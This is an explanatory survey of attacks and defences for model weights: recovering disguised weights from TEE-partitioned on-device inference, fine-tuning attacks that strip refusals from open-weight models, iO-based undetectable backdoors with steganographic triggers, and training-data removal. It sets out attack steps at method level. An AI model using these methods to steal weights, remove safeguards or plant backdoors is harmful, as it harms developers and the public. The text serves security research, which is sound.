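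The results also depend heavily on the program. De Sutter points out that a compiler can sometimes remove mixed Boolean-arithmetic if its variables happen to be constant. A vendor may therefore have to retest the same settings for each new version of a product. Combining several protections is standard practice, but studies rarely measure how much each one adds to the combination.

The tests of virtualization have the same gaps. Kalysch and colleagues measured the length of recordings, Sudhir and colleagues compared control-flow graphs with other protections off, and Elastic checked whether a model found one password. A publisher can't use these results to estimate how many weeks a skilled team would need to break a complete commercial product with all its protections on.

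## Disguised model weights on users' devices

White-box AES is designed to hide a 16-byte key. A company that installs its AI model on customers' phones and laptops may want to hide billions of numbers, the weights it paid to train. The customer is again a white-box attacker and can copy whatever the graphics chip processes.

The company could run the whole model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), but on most devices the TEE is too small and slow. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives figures for LLaMA-3 8B, a language model with eight billion weights. One matrix in each of its 32 layers takes 224 MB in the number format that secure schemes use, while a TEE on an ARM chip may have only 16 to 64 MB. Multiplying by that matrix on a TEE's processor takes over 70 milliseconds per layer, which adds more than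 two seconds for every token the model writes. Some recent NVIDIA server chips can protect a whole model, but few customers own one.

Researchers have therefore divided the work between the TEE and the unprotected graphics chip, an approach called TEE-shielded partitioning. The TEE keeps some secret keys and does the light calculations, while the graphics chip multiplies by disguised weights.

### Computing with a disguised matrix

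Most of a neural network's running time goes to multiplying a row of inputs by matrices of weights. Take the input x = (1, 1, 2) and a secret matrix with columns a = (2, 1, 0), b = (0, 2, 1) and c = (1, 0, 2). The correct outputs are 3, 4 and 5, where the first is 1·2 + 1·1 + 2·0.

Before the chip receives the matrix, the TEE multiplies each column by a secret number and adds a secret multiple of a mask, here v = (3, 3, 3). It then shuffles the columns. The table keeps the columns in their original order to make the steps easier to follow.

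| Step | Column a | Column b | Column c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret weights | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 1) | (1, 0, 2) |
| Scale by 3, 2 and 4 | (6, 3, 0) | (0, 4, 2) | (4, 0, 8) |
| Add 1, 2 and 3 times v | (9, 6, 3) | (6, 10, 8) | (13, 9, 17) |
| Chip multiplies by x | 21 | 32 | 56 |
| TEE subtracts 1, 2 and 3 times 12 | 9 | 8 | 20 |
| TEE divides by 3, 2 and 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The TEE calculates the 12 itself, as the product of x and the mask v. This takes little computation because the TEE can use the same product for every column. For a matrix with 768 columns, the chip calculates 768 such products and the TEE only one.

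### What each disguise leaves visible

Shuffling reorders the columns without changing the numbers in them. Scaling changes the numbers but keeps their proportions, so (6, 3, 0) still has the secret column's ratio of 2:1:0. If the column is drawn as an arrow, scaling has made it longer but left its direction the same.

Some designers instead add a sparse mask, which alters only a few weights. One scheme, NNSplitter, changes about 0.002% of them, or roughly 12 entries in a 768-by-768 matrix, and leaves the rest unchanged and visible. A shared mask like v changes every entry and the direction of every arrow, but it shifts all the arrows along the same line.

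These traces are most useful to an attacker who can compare them with something, such as a public base model. Companies often build a private model by fine-tuning a public one, which means training it a little further on their own data. This usually changes the weights only slightly. Zheng, Li and Ding (2026) note in *MirageNet* that the private weights still point in nearly the same directions as the public ones, and they designed their disguise to hide this similarity.

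Suppose the public model has the column (2.1, 0.9, 0) where the private one has (2, 1, 0). An attacker who finds (6, 3, 0) among the shuffled and scaled columns can see that it points in almost the same direction as the public column, and can work out its original position and approximate scale. In 2025 Wang and co-workers used this method, which they called ArrowMatch, against five kinds of disguise based on shuffling and scaling.

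### How ArrowCloak came apart

Wang and colleagues also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which combines shuffling, scaling and a shared mask, as in the table. It makes the mask by adding the secret columns together with random coefficients. In the example, v is simply a + b + c. The masked columns no longer resemble the public ones, and ArrowMatch did little better against them than an attacker with only black-box access.

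In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (August 2026), Liu, Ouyang and colleagues showed how to remove the mask. The mask is the sum of hundreds of columns, so it is much larger than any one of them and dominates the disguised matrix. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, finds the direction in which the columns vary most. In the three models where Liu and colleagues measured the error, this direction was within 0.032 degrees of the mask's.

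The attacker then deletes the part of every column that lies in this direction. In the example, all three entries of the mask are equal, so the attacker subtracts each column's average from its entries:

- (9, 6, 3) becomes (3, 0, −3).
- (6, 10, 8) becomes (−2, 2, 0).
- (13, 9, 17) becomes (0, −4, 4).

The same subtraction turns the secret columns into (1, 0, −1), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1). The disguised columns are now exactly 3, 2 and 4 times these, so the subtraction has removed the mask and left only the scaling. The attacker doesn't have the secret columns, so they apply the same subtraction to the public ones and look for the best one-to-one match with the disguised columns. The public column (2.1, 0.9, 0) becomes (1.1, −0.1, −1), which is clearly closest to (3, 0, −3).

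Finally, the attacker estimates each column's scale and mask from its public counterpart and reverses them. For the first column, the best fit is a scale of about 2.84 instead of 3, and the recovered column is about (2.06, 1.00, −0.06), which is closer to the private column than the public one was. The attack therefore recovers much of what the company added by fine-tuning.

The attacker needs the disguised weights and the exact public model the company started from, but not the TEE's secrets, the training data or any answers from the private model. On BERT, a small language model, the attack took 11.5 seconds.

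| Model and task | Private model's score | Copy's score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, classifying images | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT, judging sentiment | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, judging sentiment | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |
| ViT, outlining polyps in medical images | 89.61% | 87.58% | 98.35% |

The scores are accuracies, except in the last row, where they measure how well the model's outlines overlap the correct ones. Liu and colleagues also attacked two image generators and matched every column, but the copies' pictures differed in their details from those the original models produced. All these models are small by current standards.

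The attack depends on choosing the right public model. When Liu and colleagues compared the disguised GPT-2 with an independently trained version, they matched only 0.09% of the columns, and the copy's accuracy fell to 51.83%, about the same as guessing. But an attacker can test several candidates and identify the right one by its much clearer matches.

ArrowCloak's designers had argued that recovering the weights was as hard as learning with errors (LWE), the lattice problem behind compute-and-compare obfuscation. But they showed only that ArrowCloak's equations can be written in a form that resembles LWE, not that breaking ArrowCloak would require solving LWE. In a real LWE problem, the matrix is random and the errors are independent of it, whereas in ArrowCloak both depend on the private weights. Liu and colleagues also built a model whose fine-tuning changes had the bell-shaped distribution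 the argument required, and still matched 99.9% of its columns.

A designer could use more masks, so that the attacker has to delete more directions and loses more of the private weights with them. On BERT, 256 masks reduced the copy's agreement with the original to 74.43%, and 512 reduced it to 48.05%, which is no better than chance on a two-way task. But with 512 masks, the TEE does about as much arithmetic as it would running all the protected multiplications itself, so there is no reason to use the graphics chip.

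### Combining the usual disguises

In September 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, asked whether a cleverer combination of the same steps would be safer. They described seven published schemes using four operations: shuffling, scaling, sparse masks and low-rank masks, which add multiples of a few shared vectors. They proved that any affordable sequence of these operations, however long, can be rewritten as

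(W + S + L)DΠ,

where W contains the secret weights, S is a sparse mask, L is a low-rank mask, D scales the columns and Π shuffles them. Repeating the operations therefore produces nothing new, and an attack on this one form covers every combination.

Their attack uses several disguised versions of the same weights, which an attacker can collect because many schemes regularly change their keys. The attacker matches the columns of two versions by counting the independent directions among them. Suppose each version has a mask made from two vectors, and the attacker takes 32 columns from each. If both sets come from the same 32 secret columns, the 64 disguised columns span only 36 independent directions: 32 from the weights and four from the masks. If one column differs, there are 37. The attacker swaps columns until the count falls to 36, then extends the match to the rest of the matrix.

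With four matched versions, the attacker can work out the low-rank masks and subtract them. The attacker then uses the public base model to recover the original order of the columns and to help locate the entries that the sparse mask changed. Finally, the attacker fine-tunes the copy on examples labelled by the private model, at most 1% as many as the company used for training.

Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on ten combinations of model and task, with models of up to 1.5 billion weights. The copies averaged between 89.97% and 90.63% accuracy, depending on the scheme. An attacker with the undisguised weights got 91.11%. An attacker who ignored the disguised weights and fine-tuned the public model on the same few examples got 62.51%, so a perfect disguise would have kept the attacker near that level. Fine-tuning the disguised weights directly gave only about 40%, so the schemes stop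 an attacker who doesn't try to undo them, which may be why they looked secure.

Zhou and colleagues then proposed two further operations, which mix several columns together and several rows together. With these, the same attack averaged 62.23%. However, they didn't adapt the attack to the new disguise, and they don't claim it would survive an attacker who did.

### Noise that comes from a short list

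The attack that Saini and colleagues published in February 2026 needs no public base model. It targets schemes in which the TEE has to disguise the inputs as well as the weights. In one such scheme, TransLinkGuard, the chip holds shuffled weights, and the TEE shuffles each input to match. Anyone who saw an input before and after shuffling could work out the secret order, so the TEE first adds random noise m to the input. The chip's result then contains an unwanted term, mW, which the TEE subtracts.

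Calculating mW for fresh noise takes as much work as the multiplication the TEE was meant to avoid. In a test with LLaMA-3 8B, the first token took 187 seconds. A designer can instead choose a few noise vectors, say ten, and precompute their products with W. Each time, the TEE mixes the vectors in random proportions and mixes the stored products in the same proportions. This reduced the wait to 3.61 seconds.

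The mixed noise looks different every time, but it always lies in the same ten-dimensional subspace of the 14,336-dimensional input space. The attacker first sends all-zero inputs to the TEE, which returns pure noise. Slightly more than ten of these samples reveal the whole subspace, and the attacker can then filter the noise out of any later result. Next, the attacker sends an input with a single 1 in the first position, removes the noise and sees where the 1 has moved. Repeating this for every position reveals the secret order.

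Recovering one layer's secrets took about 6.2 minutes for LLaMA-3 8B and 101 minutes for a model with 405 billion weights. The reconstructed 8B model scored 82.34% on a test of school mathematics, the same as the original, and ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18 because it no longer needed the TEE. Using only some of the noise vectors each time, or preparing a longer list, slowed the attack but didn't stop it.

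Saini and colleagues ran the attack on their own simulation of TransLinkGuard. They argue that the scheme would need noise prepared in advance to run large models at a useful speed, so the result applies to versions that use it. Another scheme, Soter, explicitly uses a list of ten vectors, but to detect a chip that returns false results. Its TEE mixes test questions with known answers into the real work. An attacker can compare two batches of inputs to find the space that contains all the tests, then answer the tests correctly and falsify everything else.

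### Amulet's claim of perfect secrecy

*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, December 2025) promises much more than the other schemes. It claims that the disguised model gives even an attacker with unlimited computing power no information about the weights.

Amulet replaces each weight matrix W with

Q₁⁻¹WQ₂,

where Q₁ and Q₂ are secret random matrices. Every disguised column is therefore a mixture of all the secret columns, and every row a mixture of all the rows. The next layer begins with Q₂⁻¹, which cancels Q₂, so the chip can go from layer to layer without returning to the TEE. The TEE disguises the input at the start and restores the output at the end. In tests on models up to the largest GPT-2, Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model, but was eight to nine times faster than running everything in the TEE.

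The non-linear steps between the matrices are difficult to handle. ReLU, a common one, replaces negative numbers with zero, which gives the wrong answer if the numbers are mixed together. Amulet therefore gives the chip extra matrices that temporarily turn the mixture into a shuffled list of the true values, each multiplied by random positive numbers. ReLU works correctly on this list, and the chip then restores the mixture.

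The secrecy claim assumes that the TEE is perfect and leaks nothing through timing or power use. The TEE must also prepare fresh random masks for every run, although it can keep the same disguised weights. Users are allowed to see only the model's final answer, such as a label, and not its confidence scores. Mao and colleagues don't try to prevent an attacker from training a copy on those answers.

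None of the three 2026 attacks targeted Amulet, and their results don't carry over to it directly, because it mixes whole rows and columns. But there are reasons to doubt Amulet's proof, which argues that every possible W could have produced any given disguised matrix with some choice of Q₁ and Q₂. That doesn't show that every W is equally likely. Doubling all the weights doubles every number in the disguised matrix, so someone who knows how Amulet chooses Q₁ and Q₂ learns something about the size of the weights.

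That leak is minor, but the extra matrices for ReLU may cause a serious one. In the published formula, each column of one of these matrices is made by multiplying every entry in a column of Q₂⁻¹ by every entry in a column of another random matrix. If the two columns are (2, 1) and (3, 5), the chip receives (6, 10, 3, 5). The first half is twice the second, which reveals the 2:1 ratio in the hidden column. If the software follows the formula, an attacker could apparently recover Q₂⁻¹ this way, apart from the order of its columns and a common factor, and use it to strip the disguise from the weights. The proof assumes that the combined matrix is safe to reveal because the matrices used to make it are random, and doesn't address whether they can be separated. Amulet's guarantee therefore needs independent checking before anyone relies on it.

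### The resemblance to white-box AES

Both ArrowCloak and white-box AES wrap secret functions in random encodings. In both cases, attackers were able to remove the encodings with algebra because they knew the structure underneath. They could check their guesses against the public S-box for AES and against the public base model for a fine-tuned model.

Designers have less freedom in disguising a model than in disguising a white-box cipher. Chow's AES tables could include non-linear encodings, but a graphics chip has to multiply by the disguised matrix, and the TEE has to correct the result with little computation. This restricts designers mostly to linear operations, which are the easiest to solve for. Their advantage is that the TEE keeps the instructions for undoing the disguise out of the attacker's reach, but the attacks on ArrowCloak succeeded without those instructions.

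Someone stealing a model can also tolerate errors. While an AES key with one wrong bit is useless, a copied model that agrees with the original 98% of the time may be worth almost as much.

Model weights are also harder to replace regularly than white-box keys. A vendor can put a new key into each version of its program, but changing a model's weights substantially requires retraining it. If a company changes only the disguise, it gives the attacker another view of the same weights. Zhou and colleagues warn that changing the disguise more often can therefore make the model easier to steal.

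## Safeguards inside released model weights

A company that disguises its model's weights wants to stop customers from copying them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so it has no such secret to keep. But it may still want the model to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, no matter who runs it.

Developers usually teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with refusals. The refusals then depend on the same weights that produce every other answer, and anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it again on examples that teach it to comply.

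Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model is easier than attacking white-box AES, where the attacker must find one particular 128-bit key. A huge number of different weight settings would produce the behavior the attacker wants. Training adjusts the weights automatically, so the attacker doesn't need to know which weights produce the refusals.

Obfuscation alone doesn't stop someone from modifying a program, because its guarantees only limit what they can learn from it. If an obfuscated model still runs as a neural network, its holder can try to train it like any other.

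### Training a model to resist retraining

Tamper-resistant training is meant to prepare a model for this attack before its release. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen methods and found that they use two strategies. "Anchoring" is meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. "Self-destruction" lets the model learn it but is meant to make the model's general abilities collapse at the same time, so that the attacker is left with a useless model.

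Many of the methods rehearse the attack. Let θ stand for the model's weights. Ordinary safety training adjusts θ to reduce a loss L(θ), which is high if the model complies with harmful requests or does badly on ordinary tasks. The rehearsal adds a second term, so the developer minimises

L(θ) + λ·R(θ′),

where θ′ is what the weights become after a short simulated attack, R is a penalty on the attacked model, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. In each round, the developer attacks a copy of the model, measures the result and adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less. For anchoring, R is high if the attacked copy gives harmful answers. For self-destruction, R is high if the copy is still good at ordinary tasks. One such method, CTRAP, trains the model so that a single simulated harmful step makes it answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error word.

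Other methods do without a rehearsal. Some minimise the worst loss that any small change δ to the weights could cause,

max L(θ + δ), for all δ up to a chosen size,

so that the refusals survive every change within that limit. Others scramble the internal activity that harmful requests produce, which leaves later training less to build on. A further group links the two kinds of learning, so that the weight changes that improve harmful answers make ordinary answers worse.

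### What TamperBench found

The designers of these defences tested them with different attacks and scoring methods, which made their results hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) put 21 open-weight models, five of them with extra defences, through the same nine kinds of tampering. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were.

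The researchers ran each attack on each model with 40 different settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. This limit matters because an attack can also damage a model's general abilities. Without the limit, the most harmful-looking version of one eight-billion-weight model scored 18% on the test, down from 59%, and a model in that state may agree to every request but be unable to help with much.

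Even with the limit, at least one attack pushed every model's harmfulness score above 0.74. The undefended models with seven or eight billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Most of the models were small by current standards, but two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion weights, reached 0.88 and 0.93 in shorter tests.

An attack called jailbreak-tuning was usually the most damaging, with the highest score on 14 of the 21 models. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, so a company that adapts a model for its own work can accidentally weaken the model's safeguards.

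Among the five defended models, the one trained with a method called TAR resisted attacks best. Its worst score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But before any attack, it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to each of three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two of the defences lowered the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, no better than guessing among the test's ten options, and the malicious attacks still reached an average harmfulness of at least 0.70.

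The defences did better against a deliberately weakened attack, a short fine-tuning run with only 2% harmful data. A defence called Booster, with its settings tuned for this attack, reduced the harmfulness of one model from 0.56 to 0.07. That could help a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers, where it can limit the training and check the data. It is much less useful once the weights are public. Against full-strength fine-tuning, every tuned version of the defences still left harmfulness at 0.82 or higher.

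These results fit an earlier review by Casper and co-workers, which Hossain and colleagues cite. Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other researchers tested the defences, the best resisted only several hundred.

### How resistance wears off

Zloczower and colleagues attribute the gap to the order in which the two sides act. The developer must choose a defence before releasing the model, and the attacker then decides how long to train. Every defence the researchers surveyed assumes a limited attacker, for example one who makes small changes or trains for a few steps, but nothing enforces those limits after release.

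As a simplified example, suppose a defence preserves the refusals under any change to the weights of total size up to 1, and each step of an attack moves the weights by 0.002 in the same direction. After 500 steps, the refusals are no longer guaranteed. If the developer doubled the limit, the attacker could train for twice as long.

To test this, Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four models with seven or eight billion weights. They fine-tuned each defended model on the same harmful examples at three different learning rates, for a total of 72 runs, and measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during fine-tuning. They deliberately kept the attack simple and did not adapt it to any defence. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The increase ranged from 0.022 to 0.520 and averaged 0.372, on the same 0-to-1 scale that TamperBench uses.

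On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference in the end. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528. Other combinations gave different results, as these four runs at the highest learning rate show.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability, from release to end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | Rose from 0.451 to 0.537 |
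| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | Fell from 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | Fell from 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | Fell from 0.425 to 0.378 |

The last row is the best case for a durable safeguard. VAA trains the model's refusals to survive changes to the weights, with extra emphasis on the examples the model handles worst. On Zephyr, it kept harmfulness low at all three learning rates until the end of the attack. On Qwen3, it failed to keep the model harmless, but the attacker ended up with a model that scored close to chance on four-option questions, which may be nearly as good for the developer.

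However, VAA greatly reduced Zephyr's ability. The defended model scored 0.425 at release, against 0.664 for the undefended one. A developer who released such a weakened model would have trouble finding users, and an attacker could download a better one from someone else. Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once and stopped after three passes through the training data, so they don't know whether VAA would have resisted longer training. The other defences weakened as training went on, as the explanation predicts, but the measurements don't show that this happened because the weights had left a protected region.

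Partial resistance could still deter people with little money or skill, if it also covered the cheaper attacks. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that two well-known defences could fail against methods that need no fine-tuning. They concluded that a safeguard remains vulnerable if it suppresses harmful answers without removing the knowledge behind them.

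### A model and its filter in one obfuscated program

A developer might instead try to protect that knowledge with cryptographic obfuscation. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) showed that a developer could in principle apply indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) to an entire model, if iO exists for circuits. The developer converts the neural network into a circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a neural network. The new network behaves like the original except for small rounding differences.

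Suppose the developer combines a model M and a filter F into a single program P. For each prompt, P computes M's answer and returns it if it passes F, or returns a refusal if it doesn't. The developer then obfuscates P and publishes the result. This is a thought experiment, and its conclusions are inferences from Goldwasser and Rothblum's theorem that iO is a best-possible obfuscator, not published findings about AI models.

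By that theorem, the obfuscated P reveals no more than any equally large program with the same behaviour. So if at least one such program doesn't reveal the forbidden answers, the obfuscated P doesn't either, even to someone who edits the code or retrains the network.

Whether a program can hide the forbidden answers depends on how they relate to the permitted ones. For example, a tiny model might answer the questions 0 to 9 with the formula 3x + 7, with a filter that refuses question 5. Someone who has the program can ask questions 4 and 6, get 19 and 25, and work out that the missing answer is 22. The same is true of every program with this behaviour, so no obfuscator can hide the answer.

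The model's answer to question 5 could instead be 8,412, a number unrelated to the formula. A second program could apply the formula to the other nine questions and refuse the fifth without containing 8,412. Padding makes the two programs equal in size, so the obfuscated P must hide the number as well as the second program does. The holder can't recover it by disconnecting the filter, because the same method would have to produce 8,412 from a program that doesn't contain it.

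In this second case, the developer could have deleted the number. But iO only requires that the harmless program exist. In a real model, the developer might have no idea which of several billion weights store a dangerous fact, and with iO they wouldn't need to find out, as long as they padded P enough.

The condition is hard to meet, though, because the harmless program must match P word for word on every possible prompt. A second model trained without the dangerous material would not qualify, because it would phrase some of its permitted answers differently. The harmless program must also reproduce the filter's mistakes. If a cleverly worded request gets past F, P answers it, and so does every program with the same behaviour.

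A laboratory's unpublished recipe might resemble the number 8,412, if none of the model's other knowledge depends on it. Much of what developers want a model to refuse is more like the formula, because a model that can explain ordinary chemistry or fix software has already learned a large part of what it would need to help someone make a poison or break into a computer. For most forbidden answers, nobody knows whether any program could hide them.

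Even if one did, the holder could still do harm with the permitted answers by splitting a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions and combining the results. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for such patterns and close the account, but nobody monitors a copy on the attacker's computer.

The holder could also train another model, without a filter, on the permitted answers. This copy would lack any facts that the obfuscation hid, but the holder could teach it those facts from other sources. Or the holder could leave the obfuscated program unchanged and add a second model to handle the requests it refuses.

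The scheme requires too much computation to be practical for now. A model with eight billion weights performs roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions for each token it writes. If each operation takes at least a hundred logic gates, that makes more than a trillion gates per token, and iO is still too slow for far smaller programs. Even if the scheme worked, it would remove much of the reason for releasing weights, because the obfuscation would also hinder researchers and companies that want to study and adapt them.

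### Backdoors are easier to hide than filters

iO could do more for someone who wants to sabotage a model. A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a model's output when the input contains a secret trigger. Kalavasis and colleagues imagine a bank that hires a consultancy to build a model for judging loan applications. The consultancy plants a backdoor and then sells guaranteed approvals, telling each customer which trivial details to alter in their financial records. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds nothing wrong.

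In 2022 Goldwasser and co-workers proved that a developer can give any such model a backdoor that an efficient tester with only black-box access cannot detect. For testers who can also read the weights, they proved this only for a few special kinds of model. Kalavasis and colleagues extended the second result to any neural network that its developer obfuscates with iO before handing it over, assuming that iO and one-way functions exist.

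Their design uses a pseudorandom generator G, like the one in the punctured-key cipher. The saboteur picks a secret string s\* and stores t = G(s\*) in the model. The model then reads the least important bits of each input, such as the last digits of a salary, as a string s and a digital signature. It gives the saboteur's chosen output if

G(s) = t and the signature is valid for the rest of the input.

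Otherwise it gives its normal output. The signature prevents customers from passing the trick on, because seeing one altered application doesn't let them produce a valid signature for another.

iO doesn't directly cover this case, since the sabotaged model and the clean one behave differently on triggered inputs. The proof therefore takes two steps, much like the proof that a punctured key stays hidden.

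1. Replace t with a truly random string. For the same reasons as in that proof, an efficient tester can't notice, and almost certainly no input triggers the rule any more.
2. The model now behaves exactly like the clean one on every input. Once both are the same size, iO makes their obfuscated versions indistinguishable.

So the bank could inspect every weight and still not be able to tell a sabotaged model from a clean one. For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues hide the trigger inside an ordinary-looking prompt using steganography, which conceals one message within another.

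The result assumes that honest developers obfuscate their models too, because if only saboteurs did, the obfuscation itself would be a warning. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical and leave open whether heuristic obfuscation could make them practical. An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. The bank could train a new model on the old one's answers to ordinary applications, which would almost never contain the trigger, so the new model should have no way to learn the rule.

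The same proof doesn't apply to a refusal filter. A long random trigger is as hard to find as a strong password, but a refusal filter has to react to requests that anyone can type. A single forbidden question is enough to tell a filtered model from an unfiltered one, so replacing one with the other, as the proof requires, would be noticeable.

The filter also has to block something that the rest of the program can do, while the saboteur only has to hide that a rule exists. If iO became practical, it could therefore hide a trigger under standard assumptions. Whether it could secure a broad filter would still depend on whether there is an equivalent program that doesn't contain the forbidden answers.

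### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can instead try to release a model that never learned the dangerous material. Retraining could still remove the model's refusals, but its answers would then contain less dangerous information.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried a version of this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly three trillion weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company announced the change as fears grew that more autonomous AI could accelerate hacking. According to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and compared the released model with a version trained on the uncut data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81%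 of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for the other version.

The cuts roughly doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for the uncut version and 81% for the released one, so the cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement. They also did little to limit what attackers can download, because DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test.

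Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training, which probably helps explain the small effect. If the company cut material only from the added training, all of K3's existing knowledge of attacks remained. Another likely reason is that hacking draws on general programming skill, which the extra training improved a great deal. Much of the skill needed to navigate and repair a large program is also useful for breaking into one. In the thought experiment's terms, this knowledge is closer to the formula than to the isolated number.

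The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the released model on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June 2026, although neither completed the hardest range. Even after the cuts, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach this level.

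Removing data could work better for specialised facts that a model can't derive from its other knowledge. An attacker who only removes a refusal can use facts that are already in the weights, but one who wants to restore missing facts has to obtain the material first. They could then train the model on it or, if the model has good general skills, may only need to paste it into a prompt.

These studies offer little evidence about how hard it is to restore missing knowledge. Hossain and colleagues tested only refusal-based defences, and they name removing knowledge as a separate approach that their benchmark could cover. Moonshot's scores don't show how much training the released model would need to return to 90.5%.

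The closest test involves one of the six defences that Zloczower and colleagues studied, which tries to make a finished model unlearn something. The method was designed to remove dangerous biological knowledge, but they adapted it to make models unlearn harmful answers in general. Harmfulness rose again in all 12 of its runs. This suggests that unlearning may only suppress what a model has already absorbed. It is much weaker evidence about a model that never saw the material, because further training can't restore knowledge the model never had.
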